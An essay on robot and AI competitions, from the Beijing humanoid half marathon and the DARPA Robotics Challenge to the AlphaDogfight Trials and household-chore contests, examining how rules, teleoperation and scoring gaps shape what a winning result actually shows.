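Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Only six of 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. More than 100 teams took part in the second race, on April 19, 2026. Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50:26, faster than the human record of 57:20 that Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set a month earlier.

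Scientific American described Lightning as built for running rather than housework. It was 1.69 meters tall, with legs of about 95 centimeters, more than half its height. Yanran Ding, a Michigan roboticist, told the magazine that the fastest robots had huge hip and knee motors, a lean torso, and arms just big enough to help with balance. Their shins and feet were light to reduce the energy lost each time a foot hit the ground. Motors that can manage a short sprint overheat on a long run, so Honor used a liquid cooling system adapted from its smartphones.

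The 21.1-kilometer course had 22 turns, slopes of up to 8% and more than ten types of terrain, and it was mapped in advance. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) describes a rehearsal on the night of April 11, when over 70 teams ran the full official distance under race rules. On race day, barriers or strips of greenery kept the human runners out of the robots' lane. The robots started 30 seconds apart, each with a judge alongside in a golf cart, and support crews followed. Lightning hit a barricade and fell in the last stretch, but it still won after people helped it up.

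Human runners also benefit from marked routes and marshals, but they can run without them. The race did not test whether Lightning could run without the map, the barriers or the crew.

### Multiplying by 1.2

Most of the robots had a human operator. Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) reported that 38% of teams had registered for autonomous navigation. The organizers ranked all the teams together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage more teams to try autonomous navigation.

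The rule that multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2 decided the race. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that another Honor robot, under remote control, had the fastest time at 48:19. The multiplier raised this to about 57:59, well behind Lightning's time and those of two other autonomous Honor robots, which took roughly 51 and 53 minutes. The remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in less than 42:02 to beat Lightning.

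Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, one of the organizers, told Chinese state media that autonomous navigation was a foundation for using humanoids in daily life. The multiplier is a reasonable way to encourage work on it. But Lightning needed only 4% more time than the fastest remote-controlled robot. Perhaps it navigated extremely well, or perhaps following a mapped, fenced route was the easy part. Running the same race on an unfamiliar course would have helped show which.

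### Sprinting into a wall

In August 2026, Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games, which had 51 events. On the first day, two robots ran 100 meters in 9.47 and 9.39 seconds, both faster than Usain Bolt's record. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reported that most of that day's sprinters then crashed into the padded wall at the end of the track and that one caught fire. Four days later, Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

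Human sprinters can all stop after a race, so nobody thinks to test them on it. A robot's builders get no credit in a sprint for what the robot does after the finish line, and if there is padding at the end of the track, they can put off working on braking.

Honor's Lightning is a good runner, and its ability did transfer to other distances. After winning over 21 kilometers, it ran 100 meters in 8.94 seconds at the games. Three of the four robots in the 400-meter final were Lightnings, entered by different teams, and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) lists times under the human record of 43.03 seconds for all four.

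A less publicized event at the games was better evidence of wider ability. One humanoid played tennis against a person, so it had to respond to shots its builders could not have known in advance.

### Disagreement about the race

Rodney Brooks, who had warned for years against inferring competence from performance, called the half marathon "a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to the old races between horses and cars. He objected to the premapped course and the number of helpers, but his main complaint was about safety. Because the robots did not have to deal with people at all, he saw nothing useful in the result. He said that running safely through a crowd would have been "amazing".

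Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build the running robot Cassie, agreed that there was no scientific advance in how the robots ran, and credited engineering and investment for the improvement since 2025. Fern was more generous than Brooks about navigation, saying that the self-navigating robots did meet the definition of autonomy for their task, much as an early self-driving car did when it could stay in its lane. Fern called this "specialized autonomy". A scientifically interesting test, in Fern's view, would be to put a robot in an unfamiliar place and ask it to get through a crowded market without hitting anyone.

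Jonathan Hurst, who created Cassie with Fern and co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, thought the critics were setting a very high bar, like people who complained that the first cars could not fly. Cassie ran five kilometers outdoors in 2021. Hurst believes it was the first two-legged robot to do so with a running gait learned by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Hardly anyone noticed at the time. Five years later, teams around the world can do the same at a fraction of the cost, and Hurst regards the race as a turning point for interest in the field. He has a commercial stake in that interest, but the method has spread. Zhou (2026), writing for the Xinhua news agency in *Letter from China*, reported that many teams in Beijing ran the same few commercial models and competed mainly on software.

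Ding saw the race chiefly as a demonstration of hardware, and this interpretation fits the evidence best. Knowing the route in advance does not stop a motor from overheating or a knee joint from breaking. Most of the robots failed to finish in 2025, but a year later the best robot ran for 50 minutes at a speed no human has sustained over that distance. Honor's engineers hope to use the cooling system and the sturdier structure in industrial machines, and neither depends on the racecourse.

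Ding also said that hardware is no longer the limit and that developers can now concentrate on algorithms. That may be true of legs, but the race provided no evidence about hands, since the fastest robots used their arms for balance.

### Special hardware in warehouses

For someone who wants a job done, a tool that removes the need for a skill is often better than a machine that has the skill. A warehouse with a good suction arm, for example, can have a human worker pick the items that suction can't hold, such as mesh pencil cups. Correll and colleagues suggested that simple approaches might be more promising for critical applications, even though general-purpose robots are an important goal. In their survey of the 2015 teams, 15 of 25 agreed that human-like hands were not a precondition for the wide use of autonomous robots.

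Such a buyer needs to know how much of the stock the arm can handle, how fast, and how much work each new product takes. By these measures the contest winners improved but remained far behind people. A human picker handles about 400 items an hour. The Berlin robot managed about 30 in 2015, with a 16% failure rate. Cartman's builders put its speed at about 120 picks an hour, counting failed attempts. In their day-long test, it made 622 successful grasps in 7.2 hours, or about 86 an hour.

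Neither the picking contest nor the half marathon measured how a robot behaves with people close by. Hurst's company has spent much of the past two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to work safely in a warehouse. An arm in a fenced cell avoids most of that problem because people stay out of its reach.

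## Human operators behind the robot

The Red Team's route editors had to finish before their desert robots set off. In other contests, people keep helping during the run. They watch through the robot's cameras, choose what it should reach for, and correct it when something goes wrong. This is teleoperation, in which a person fully or partly controls a robot from a distance. Spectators can easily miss it. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in 2015, people in the grandstand cheered when a robot opened a door, while its operators sat in a garage about a quarter of a mile away.

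### Eight tasks in an hour

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation made it dangerous for people to assess the damage, and robots were little help. The following year DARPA announced its Robotics Challenge, a contest to develop robots that could use ordinary tools and vehicles in damaged buildings under human supervision. It held a simulated round and trials in 2013, and the finals on June 5 and 6, 2015, in Pomona, California, with a first prize of $2 million. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma, 2018) collects accounts of the contest by the organizers and many of the teams.

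Each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, worth one point each. The robot had to drive a utility vehicle around two barriers, get out, go through a door, turn a valve full circle, cut a hole in drywall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb four steps. Teams could choose between loose debris and tilted concrete blocks for the rubble. The surprise task involved a large lever on the first day. On the second, the robot had to move a plug from one socket to another, where magnets helped hold it.

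Teams had two runs, and only the better one counted. DARPA ranked teams by points and broke ties by how soon they scored their last point. The robots ran on batteries and had no safety rope. If one fell, its team could go onto the course and stand it up, but would lose at least ten minutes.

### A deliberately bad radio link

Gill Pratt managed the contest for DARPA. According to *Human-robot Teams Compete June 5 at DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015), his critical goal was to improve how people and robots work together when they are far apart and the connection is bad. He told reporters that the robots' bodies were not the most important part of the technology. Communications are among the first things to fail in a disaster, so a robot needs enough intelligence to open a door without second-by-second instructions.

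DARPA imitated this by routing all radio traffic through equipment that could block or slow it. Operators had two channels, and the rules treated four tasks as indoors, although the whole course was outdoors.

| Channel | Driving, getting out, door, stairs | Valve, wall, surprise, rubble |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, from robot to operators | About 300 megabits per second | The same speed, but in one-second bursts between blackouts of up to 30 seconds |
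| Slow, in both directions | 9,600 bits per second | 9,600 bits per second |

The fast channel carried camera images and 3D scans, while the slow one carried commands to the robot and brief reports on its state. An operator who sent a command early in the indoor tasks might have to wait half a minute to see the result. The blackouts became shorter as the run went on and stopped after about 45 minutes, so that teams with less autonomous robots could still score.

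DARPA reasoned that a robot is more autonomous if it exchanges less data to do the same task in the same time. But the blackouts restricted the timing of the data much more than the amount. A single burst carried as much as the slow channel could carry in almost nine hours. Even with 30-second blackouts, the fast channel averaged nearly 10 megabits per second. Operators could get plenty of pictures by waiting, and they had an hour to complete eight tasks that a person of no particular athletic ability did in about two minutes in informal tests.

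Teams also designed their software around the pattern. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an account by the company that supplied the equipment, describes teams that fit a full set of images and scans into a third of a second and sent three sets every second, so that at least one would get through whenever the channel opened. This design was narrow, since real interference doesn't come in one-second openings.

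Other adaptations would be useful in a real emergency. Some teams sent the robot's joint angles over the slow channel and used them to draw its current pose inside the last 3D scan. The operator could then keep working without a new scan, as long as nothing else had moved.

### What the operators did

Christopher Atkeson of Carnegie Mellon University and other members of a rival team, WPI-CMU, asked the contestants to report how much autonomy they had used and why things had gone wrong. They did so partly because Japanese newspapers had blamed a lack of autonomy for the poor results of Japan's teams. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found that the teams had divided the work between operators and robots in surprisingly similar ways. No robot was fully autonomous, even for a single task, and none was fully teleoperated.

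Typically, an operator found the valve or the drill in a camera image or 3D scan and marked it. Software then measured its exact position and size and carried out a movement that engineers had prepared for that task. If nothing went wrong, the operator often did nothing beyond marking the object. Software also kept the robot balanced and planned its walking, though operators could usually adjust the footsteps.

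Atkeson and colleagues suggested that a person could tell a more autonomous robot to turn valve 204 counterclockwise, and the robot would look up the valve's location on a map and adapt a method from a library covering many kinds of valve. Most teams' libraries had one method per task, because the teams knew in advance what kind of valve, door handle and vehicle to expect.

WPI-CMU used one of the Atlas humanoid robots that Boston Dynamics made and DARPA lent to several teams. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the team's division of labor in more detail.

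| Task | Operators | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steered and chose a speed | Worked the accelerator to hold the speed |
| Valve | Sent the robot to the valve and drew a line over it on a camera image | Located the valve precisely and guided the hand |
| Surprise task | Controlled the robot directly | Kept it balanced |
| Concrete blocks | Noticed a bad step, stopped the robot and devised a recovery | Placed the feet and kept it balanced |

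Before the run, engineers had also broken the robot's exit from the car into stages and prepared the poses for each. They had fitted the car with a pedal extension, a step, a bar to hold on to, and wooden blocks to keep the robot in the same position on the seat.

WPI-CMU's operators took the most direct control in the surprise task, which should have been the best test of transfer because it was the only task that teams could not rehearse exactly. KAIST, the Korean university that won the contest, prepared for it in a similar way. Its operators could use a joystick to move a simulated arm through a series of positions, which they then sent to the robot. Both systems could handle an unfamiliar object largely because a person worked out what to do with it.

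Human operators also did much of the adapting after MIT's Atlas fell out of the car on the first day. The fall disabled its right arm, which the team had planned to use for every task. The operators switched to the left arm and still scored seven points, missing only the drill task, which needed both hands.

KAIST's robot was capable of more autonomy than the team used. The engineers had prepared software to recognize objects and a way for the robot to drive on its own. They had people identify objects instead because they wanted recognition to be completely dependable. An operator steered the car using live video because the course was mostly straight with few obstacles. These choices were sensible, since DARPA gave no points for autonomy and a mistake could lose the team ten minutes.

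### What went wrong

Operators were also the main source of trouble. In the reports that Atkeson and colleagues collected, each of the top six teams described a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a restart or a failed task. Operators made mistakes when they hurried, but Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they were moving too fast.

IHMC, a Florida research institute that came second, described two such cases in Spenko and colleagues' book. On the first day, an operator ordered a step on the concrete blocks that the robot could not make without falling. The team had built a check to prevent bad steps but had switched it off because it rejected too many good ones. Later, with time running out, the display showed that a foot was badly placed on the stairs and the robot was visibly swaying. The operators ordered another step anyway, and the robot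 fell again, partly because of a software bug.

Other failures came from small differences between practice and the contest. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. A robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by four centimeters and fell as it came off the blocks. Engineers can expect such failures when they fit a movement closely to one set of conditions.

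### Measuring operator effort

IHMC timed its robot's run on the second day, when the robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The robot was moving for just under 18 minutes. It stood still for the other 65% of the run, mostly while people studied the situation, decided what to do and prepared the next command. It stood still for more than eight minutes in the drill task alone. Blackouts explain only part of the idle time, because almost a third of it came in tasks with a full connection.

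DARPA also commissioned an independent study of the operators. Boston Engineering (2022) led the study and graded the effort needed to control a robot's arm on three levels. At the lowest level, the operator started a prepared movement with one click. At the middle level, the operator guided the hand with a mouse or game controller. At the highest, the operator set each joint separately. No robot worked without some operator input, and the top teams used very different amounts of autonomy.

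Boston Engineering's researchers found little correlation between autonomy and success. IWL had the opposite impression, that the better robots sent less data and were probably more autonomous. But IWL gave no figures, and a team can also send less data by compressing images better. Boston Engineering's finding deserves more weight because its researchers both watched the operators at work and analyzed the data traffic.

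Preparation seemed to matter more. Among heavily trained teams, those that simulated each movement before the robot made it were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. With so few teams, other differences between them could account for some of this gap. Still, the researchers' formula, based on how teams trained and controlled their robots, predicted scores to within one point 71% of the time, while the teams' own predictions were right 45% of the time.

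### Rolling on its knees

KAIST's robot, DRC-HUBO+, was 1.7 meters tall and had two legs for walking and wheels at its knees. To roll, it knelt onto the wheels, which gave it a wider base and removed the need to balance. KAIST had seen at the 2013 trials that wheels were an advantage on flat floors. The robot rolled to and through the door and between most of the indoor tasks, and stood up when it needed its legs, as on the stairs. It won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, just before the blackouts would have stopped.

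CHIMP, built by another Carnegie Mellon team, had four limbs with tank-like tracks and could roll on all fours or stand on its hind limbs. It came third in 55 minutes and 15 seconds. CHIMP was supposed to be almost impossible to tip over, but it fell in the doorway on the first day. It then got onto all fours and carried on, the only robot in the finals to recover from a fall without human help. The robots fell 26 times altogether.

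Boston Engineering compared the seven teams whose robots could take up a stable posture with the 16 whose robots always had to balance. The stable robots fell in 2.4% of their attempts to move around, compared with 10.3% for the others. They never fell while using their hands, while the others fell in 6.7% of such attempts. Two of the seven stable robots still scored nothing.

These designs made several of the intended abilities unnecessary for most of the course:

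- **Balancing on two legs.** KAIST's robot needed to do this only where the ground was uneven or it had to reach higher. NimbRo, a German team whose robot had wheels on the ends of its four legs, scored seven points in 34 minutes without attempting the stairs.
- **Clearing debris.** DARPA had expected robots to pick up the pieces, but they were light enough for a heavy robot on wheels or tracks to push aside. KAIST had developed a method for removing debris by hand and complained that the task was too easy.
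- **Crossing rough ground.** Robots that could push through the debris had no need to try the concrete blocks. DARPA's organizers later wrote that heavier debris might have favored the walking robots.
- **Getting up.** In May 2015 DARPA was still telling reporters that a fallen robot would have to get up by itself. At the finals its team could lift it.

The knee wheels on KAIST's robot were a fair design choice. Many industrial buildings have flat floors, and the robot was more versatile because it could roll on those and walk elsewhere. Its result is weaker evidence about walking robots than a spectator might think, but IHMC's Atlas walked the whole indoor course and finished only six minutes behind.

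### "A bust"

A month after the finals, the journalist Erik Sofge called the contest a failure in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (Popular Science, 2015). He compared the tasks with those DARPA had announced in 2012, which required robots to get into the vehicle by themselves, climb a ladder and break through a concrete wall. By the finals, only the door task was more or less unchanged. People could place the robot in its seat, the ladder had been replaced by four steps, and the concrete by drywall.

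Sofge was also unimpressed by the winner, which spent most of its run standing still, including several minutes in front of the door. A team whose robot fell could lift it up and accept a penalty. In a real disaster, that would mean sending in a second robot. Sofge wanted DARPA to hold another contest in which every robot had to fall and get up.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, defended the contest two days after it ended, in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015). He acknowledged that people had made all the high-level decisions, and thought the slow channel was available too much of the time for a realistic test. He based his defense on the progress since the trials 18 months earlier, when robots had safety ropes and power cables, half an hour for each task, and much more help from their operators. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics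 Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) adds that only three of 16 teams scored more than half the available points at the trials, compared with ten of 23 at the finals.

The tasks changed in between, so those scores are an imperfect measure of progress. IHMC's own timings are better evidence. On the parts it could compare, it was about twice as fast in the finals, and the share of time its robot spent moving rose from about 20% to 35%. Templeton was right that the robots had improved quickly, but Sofge was also right that the finals tested much less than DARPA had first proposed.

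DARPA had never promised robots ready for use. Before the trials, Pratt said in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Follow-Up* that the robots would not be hardened enough to be immediately useful in a disaster. After the finals, the organizers wrote that the contest had advanced supervised autonomy and given professionals and the public a realistic baseline. They thought no team could have achieved full autonomy across such varied tasks in the time available.

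Atkeson and colleagues, who competed in the contest, argued that a robot is useless for disaster recovery if people have to go in and rescue it. Of the robots whose teams attempted every task, they thought only CHIMP and their own would have been useful, or even survived, where people could not enter. They added that neither could have coped with Fukushima. KAIST's engineers wrote that smoke, darkness or radiation could have disabled every vision system in the contest, including their own.

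### Loophole or intended product

DARPA asked for robots that people would supervise, so human control was not a loophole. Pratt said that at least half of the software's intelligence went into the operators' displays and controls. Even a slow robot with several operators could be useful if it kept people away from a damaged reactor. The organizers had described the contest accurately, and spectators who thought the robots were acting alone had misunderstood it.

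DARPA had defined supervised autonomy as needing "only infrequent, high-level human interaction" but did not score the amount of interaction. Spenko and colleagues wrote that the finals featured only modest autonomy. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of the problem and partly to the rules, which put no limit on the number of operators, made the blackouts predictable and included few enough tasks for teams to practice each one. A team could therefore make up for a robot's limitations with more people, more practice or more waiting, and WPI-CMU's operators needed months of practice.

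A high score was good evidence that a practiced crew and its robot could do these tasks over a poor connection. It was weak evidence of how an unpracticed crew would do, and weaker still of how the robot would do if it lost contact altogether. Organizers can limit human help or penalize it. A later DARPA contest, held underground, allowed each team one operator, and the Beijing half marathon gave remote-controlled robots a time penalty.

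The value of shared control also depends on the job. A driverless taxi can reuse its map, but a robot under shared control needs an operator every time it works. Rescue services can afford several skilled people per robot for a day or two. A household can't afford that to get its dishes washed unless one operator can look after many robots, and nobody at the finals tried to run more than one robot.

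## Gaps in the rules and the scoring

The radio blackouts at the rescue contest followed a known pattern, so teams could design around them. Most contests similarly leave out some difficulties of the real job, and their scoring counts only some kinds of behavior. Teams that want to win work on the behavior that earns points. If a machine can earn enough points without the ability the organizers had in mind, it can win fairly without that ability.

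### AlphaDogfight

On August 20, 2020, a program called Falco beat a fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Heron Systems, a small American company, had built Falco for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had over 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. The fights took ten minutes in all. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, online reactions ranged from "end of an era" to "just one more overhyped AI demonstration."

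The AlphaDogfight Trials prepared for a larger DARPA program, Air Combat Evolution, which aims to build pilots' trust in AI so that they can leave the flying to it and manage the wider battle. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by the organizers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who built the simulator. Eight teams competed. In the finals, their programs fought the laboratory's own agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four entered a knockout round on the third.

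### What the simulator supplied

Lockheed Martin's team, which came second, reported in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) that the simulator gave each program its own state and the opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining health, all without sensor errors. A real pilot has to find the other aircraft and keep it in view. The Air Force's training rules include procedures for pilots who lose sight of an opponent, but Falco always had its opponent's position.

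The organizers tried to give Banger the same information as Falco. A virtual-reality headset showed the opponent's distance and relative altitude, and an icon pointed toward the opponent when it was out of view. But Banger had to read these displays while flying, whereas Falco received exact numbers. However, Banger did not have to endure the g-forces of hard turns and could change tactics between fights, while the programs were not allowed to learn during the event.

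The simulated aircraft had no guns. An aircraft did damage whenever its nose pointed within about one degree of an opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away. With d as the distance in feet, the rate was:

**damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500**

The damage rate rose from 0.2 at a range of 2,500 feet to 0.8 at 1,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck, and the damage the winner had taken did not affect the result. A fight with no loser after five minutes was a draw.

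### The shots that won

Falco won by attacking from the front. DeMay and colleagues attribute its 16–4 win over Lockheed's program in the final to aggressive, very accurate forward gun attacks, and its win over Banger to quick kills at the merge, when two approaching aircraft meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by maneuvering hard and taking the fight down toward the hard deck.

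Air Force pilots may not practice such attacks on each other. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in training. It also forbids gun attacks within 9,000 feet at an aspect angle above 135 degrees. Pilots measure this angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is head-on. Since the simulator awarded damage only within 3,000 feet, every scoring shot from within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose would have broken the rule on gun attacks.

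The simulator did not enforce either limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and angle. Banger said that training under these rules builds habits, and that the AI exploited a human pilot's reluctance to risk a collision or take a head-on shot.

The simulator did penalize flying below the hard deck. In earlier trials, Heron's programs did this almost half the time when they were on the defensive, which lost them fights. Heron then made zero violations its goal for the finals, and Falco stayed above the hard deck even when Banger tried to exploit the old weakness. Heron could probably have trained Falco to keep 500 feet away as well, but it would have gained nothing by doing so.

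Lockheed's account of the final is the best evidence of how much the frontal attacks mattered. Its program scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so they did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off to set up a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept coming head-on. Falco often finished these fights with little health left. When Lockheed's program survived the first exchange, it could generally get into a better position than Falco and stay there. Pope and colleagues suspected that giving the aircraft ten times the normal health during training had made their program cautious. They thought the program might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters most.

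This suggests that a ban on head-on shots might have changed who won the trials. Banger might still have lost, since Lockheed's program also beat an Air Force weapons instructor 5–0. That program took aggressive shots from the front and side too, but it also exploited the instructor's positional mistakes.

### Would the tactics work in combat?

The Air Force's rules exist to keep pilots alive in training, and they don't apply in war. Banger said that in real combat, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy." On this view, Falco found a good tactic that human pilots had trained themselves not to use.

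That defense of the tactic is fair, but it holds only if the programs could aim as well in a real aircraft. DeMay and colleagues acknowledged that the programs' wins had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information." Javorsek said more bluntly in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the AI might have latched onto "some weird digital artifact."

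When Lockheed's engineers ran identical software on different graphics processors, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. In a simulated fight with 50 control decisions per simulated second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers avoided the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors make much larger errors, although a program trained with such errors might learn to handle them.

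The trials did show rapid learning. In November 2019 the programs struggled just to fly the aircraft. Nine months later, most could carry out various attacking and defensive maneuvers, and the second day's fights included starting positions that disadvantaged one side. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quoted Javorsek as saying that the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment," which is a narrower claim than saying it could beat a pilot in the air.

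### Flying a real F-16

DARPA then tested the larger claim by putting AI pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the first flights took place in December 2022. Four organizations supplied software, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and the results differed somewhat from those in the simulator.

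The engineers had to add limits that the contest lacked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The X-62A also had software limits, called safety trips, to keep it from flying dangerously or hitting the ground or another aircraft. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, engineers reprogrammed the AI pilots almost daily during the test periods. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

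In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers, went on to attacks and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements, coming within 2,000 feet of the F-16. The AI broke none of the training rules, and the safety pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights.

| | Simulator, August 2020 | X-62A, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Pilot in a headset | Pilot in an F-16 |
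| Closest approach | Often under 500 feet | About 2,000 feet |
| Limits on structural load | None | Added before live flights |
| Training rules | Routinely broken | No violations |
| Result against the human | 5–0 | Classified |

The flights showed that machine learning could control a fighter in close maneuvering and stay within the rules, which the contest had not tested. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the program, said in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. That is reasonable for a safety program, but without a score from real flights to compare with the 5–0 wins in the simulator, the public could not tell whether the AI could still win. A co-founder of Shield AI told The War Zone that the company's AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements,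 but did not specify the opponents or the conditions.

Other differences from combat remained. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative adversaries. The perfect information available in 2020 was therefore one of the hardest advantages to remove. Colonel James Valpiani, head of the Air Force's test pilot school, said there was no procedure for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

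### Household chores in pieces

RoboCup@Home, an international household robot contest that began in 2006, divides chores into steps and awards points for many of them. A robot sent to fetch a drink might earn points for understanding the request, finding the kitchen, recognizing the bottle and picking it up. A team with good speech recognition and navigation can therefore collect points while its robot's arm does very little.

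Suppose each of these four steps is worth 25 points. A robot that does everything except grasp the bottle scores 75 but doesn't bring its owner a drink. The score is a fair record of research progress, since three of the four abilities work, but it would be a poor guide for someone buying a robot to fetch drinks.

The organizers have responded by tying points to the underlying abilities and using the results to revise the tests. They also added a general-purpose test, in which the robot receives a command generated on the spot and has to combine several abilities to carry it out. Under a rule in the 2019 rulebook called *Deus ex Machina*, a robot could ask a person for help, for example to hand it an object it could not grasp, but it lost points for doing so. A robot with a broken gripper could still show what else it could do, without getting full points for a task in which a person did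 the grasping.

### Robots that bump into walls

Student contests have a simpler version of the problem. Croxell, Mead and Weinberg, engineers at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, entered robots in two contests in the mid-2000s and helped to run others. *Designing Robot Competitions That Promote AI Solutions* (2006), their paper, reports that the winners tended to follow fixed routines with little feedback from sensors.

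At the 2006 Beyond Botball contest, robots had to clear foam balls and a plush doll from a table. The winning team used three robots, each built for one job and equipped only with touch sensors. They drove until they hit a wall, turned about 90 degrees, ran into the next wall to straighten up, and repeated this. A competing robot from the university in Edwardsville had a camera, range finders and an arm with five joints. In another contest, held at that university, robots had to move ping-pong balls to the opponent's side of a sloping board. The best strategy was to fling the balls over the top at random and let them roll down the other side.

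Croxell and colleagues blame three features of the contests:

- **Known dimensions.** If teams know the size of the arena, they can program distances and turns in advance. RoboFest, another student contest, kept its measurements secret until the day.
- **Fixed positions.** A robot doesn't need to search for objects if they are always in the same places. Random placement makes searching necessary.
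- **Short rounds.** Looking and planning take time, so in a short round a robot that just moves has the advantage. The engineers thought this constraint mattered most.

Their suggested alternative was a class project in which a robot had 15 minutes to search a model of a damaged warehouse. Students knew the floor plan but not where the obstacles and victims were.

This evidence comes from a handful of contests and was reported by people who preferred robots with more sensing. One example only partly fits the argument. In a can-sorting contest, the leading robots used wide claws to grab cans without searching for them, but they also had five to twelve light sensors for following lines, while the Edwardsville robot had three. Their builders had chosen sensors that suited a marked floor. Still, the wall-bumping robots would have been lost if someone had moved the walls.

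### Easier conditions, partial points and missing penalties

Falco's perfect information, the household robot's points for an unfinished chore and the unpunished head-on passes call for different remedies.

Making test conditions more realistic takes a lot of time and money. DARPA needed three years and a specially modified jet to move from simulated dogfights to one in the air, and even then the aircraft lacked realistic sensors. In the meantime, organizers can list the missing difficulties next to the result. A reader who knows that Falco always had its opponent's exact position can give the 5–0 score less weight.

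When teams earn **points for partial tasks**, their totals hide gaps in ability. At the rescue finals, for example, one robot scored seven of the eight points without attempting the stairs. Organizers could award points only for complete tasks, but in a young field most teams would then score zero and couldn't be ranked. About half the teams in the first Amazon contest scored nothing even though each item counted separately. Organizers lose less by publishing the score for each ability and saying which ones a team never attempted.

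**Missing penalties** can make a score look like pure skill when part of it comes from taking risks that a professional would not take. Organizers can add a penalty once they notice the behavior, and RoboCup's soccer leagues revise their rules regularly. But organizers don't have to wait for a contestant to find the gap, because many professions already have written safety rules. Judges can count violations of those rules even if they don't affect the score. The Air Force, for example, had issued its current limits on distance and angle six weeks before Falco's victory.

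## Training on the announced tasks

Engineers prepared a movement for each task before the 2015 rescue finals. With many newer robots, a person instead steers the arms through a chore many times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. A team that works this way can prepare for a wide range of chores with little new engineering, as long as it knows which ones to record, and it can learn that from a published task list.

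### Fifteen chores

The roboticist Benjie Holson was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots kickboxed, because he thought people mostly wanted robots to do chores. In September 2025 he announced a rival contest on his blog. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set 15 tasks in five events, and Holson promised to mail a medal to the first team to complete each task.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
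|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange |
| Wet work | Wipe a countertop | Clean peanut butter off the gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

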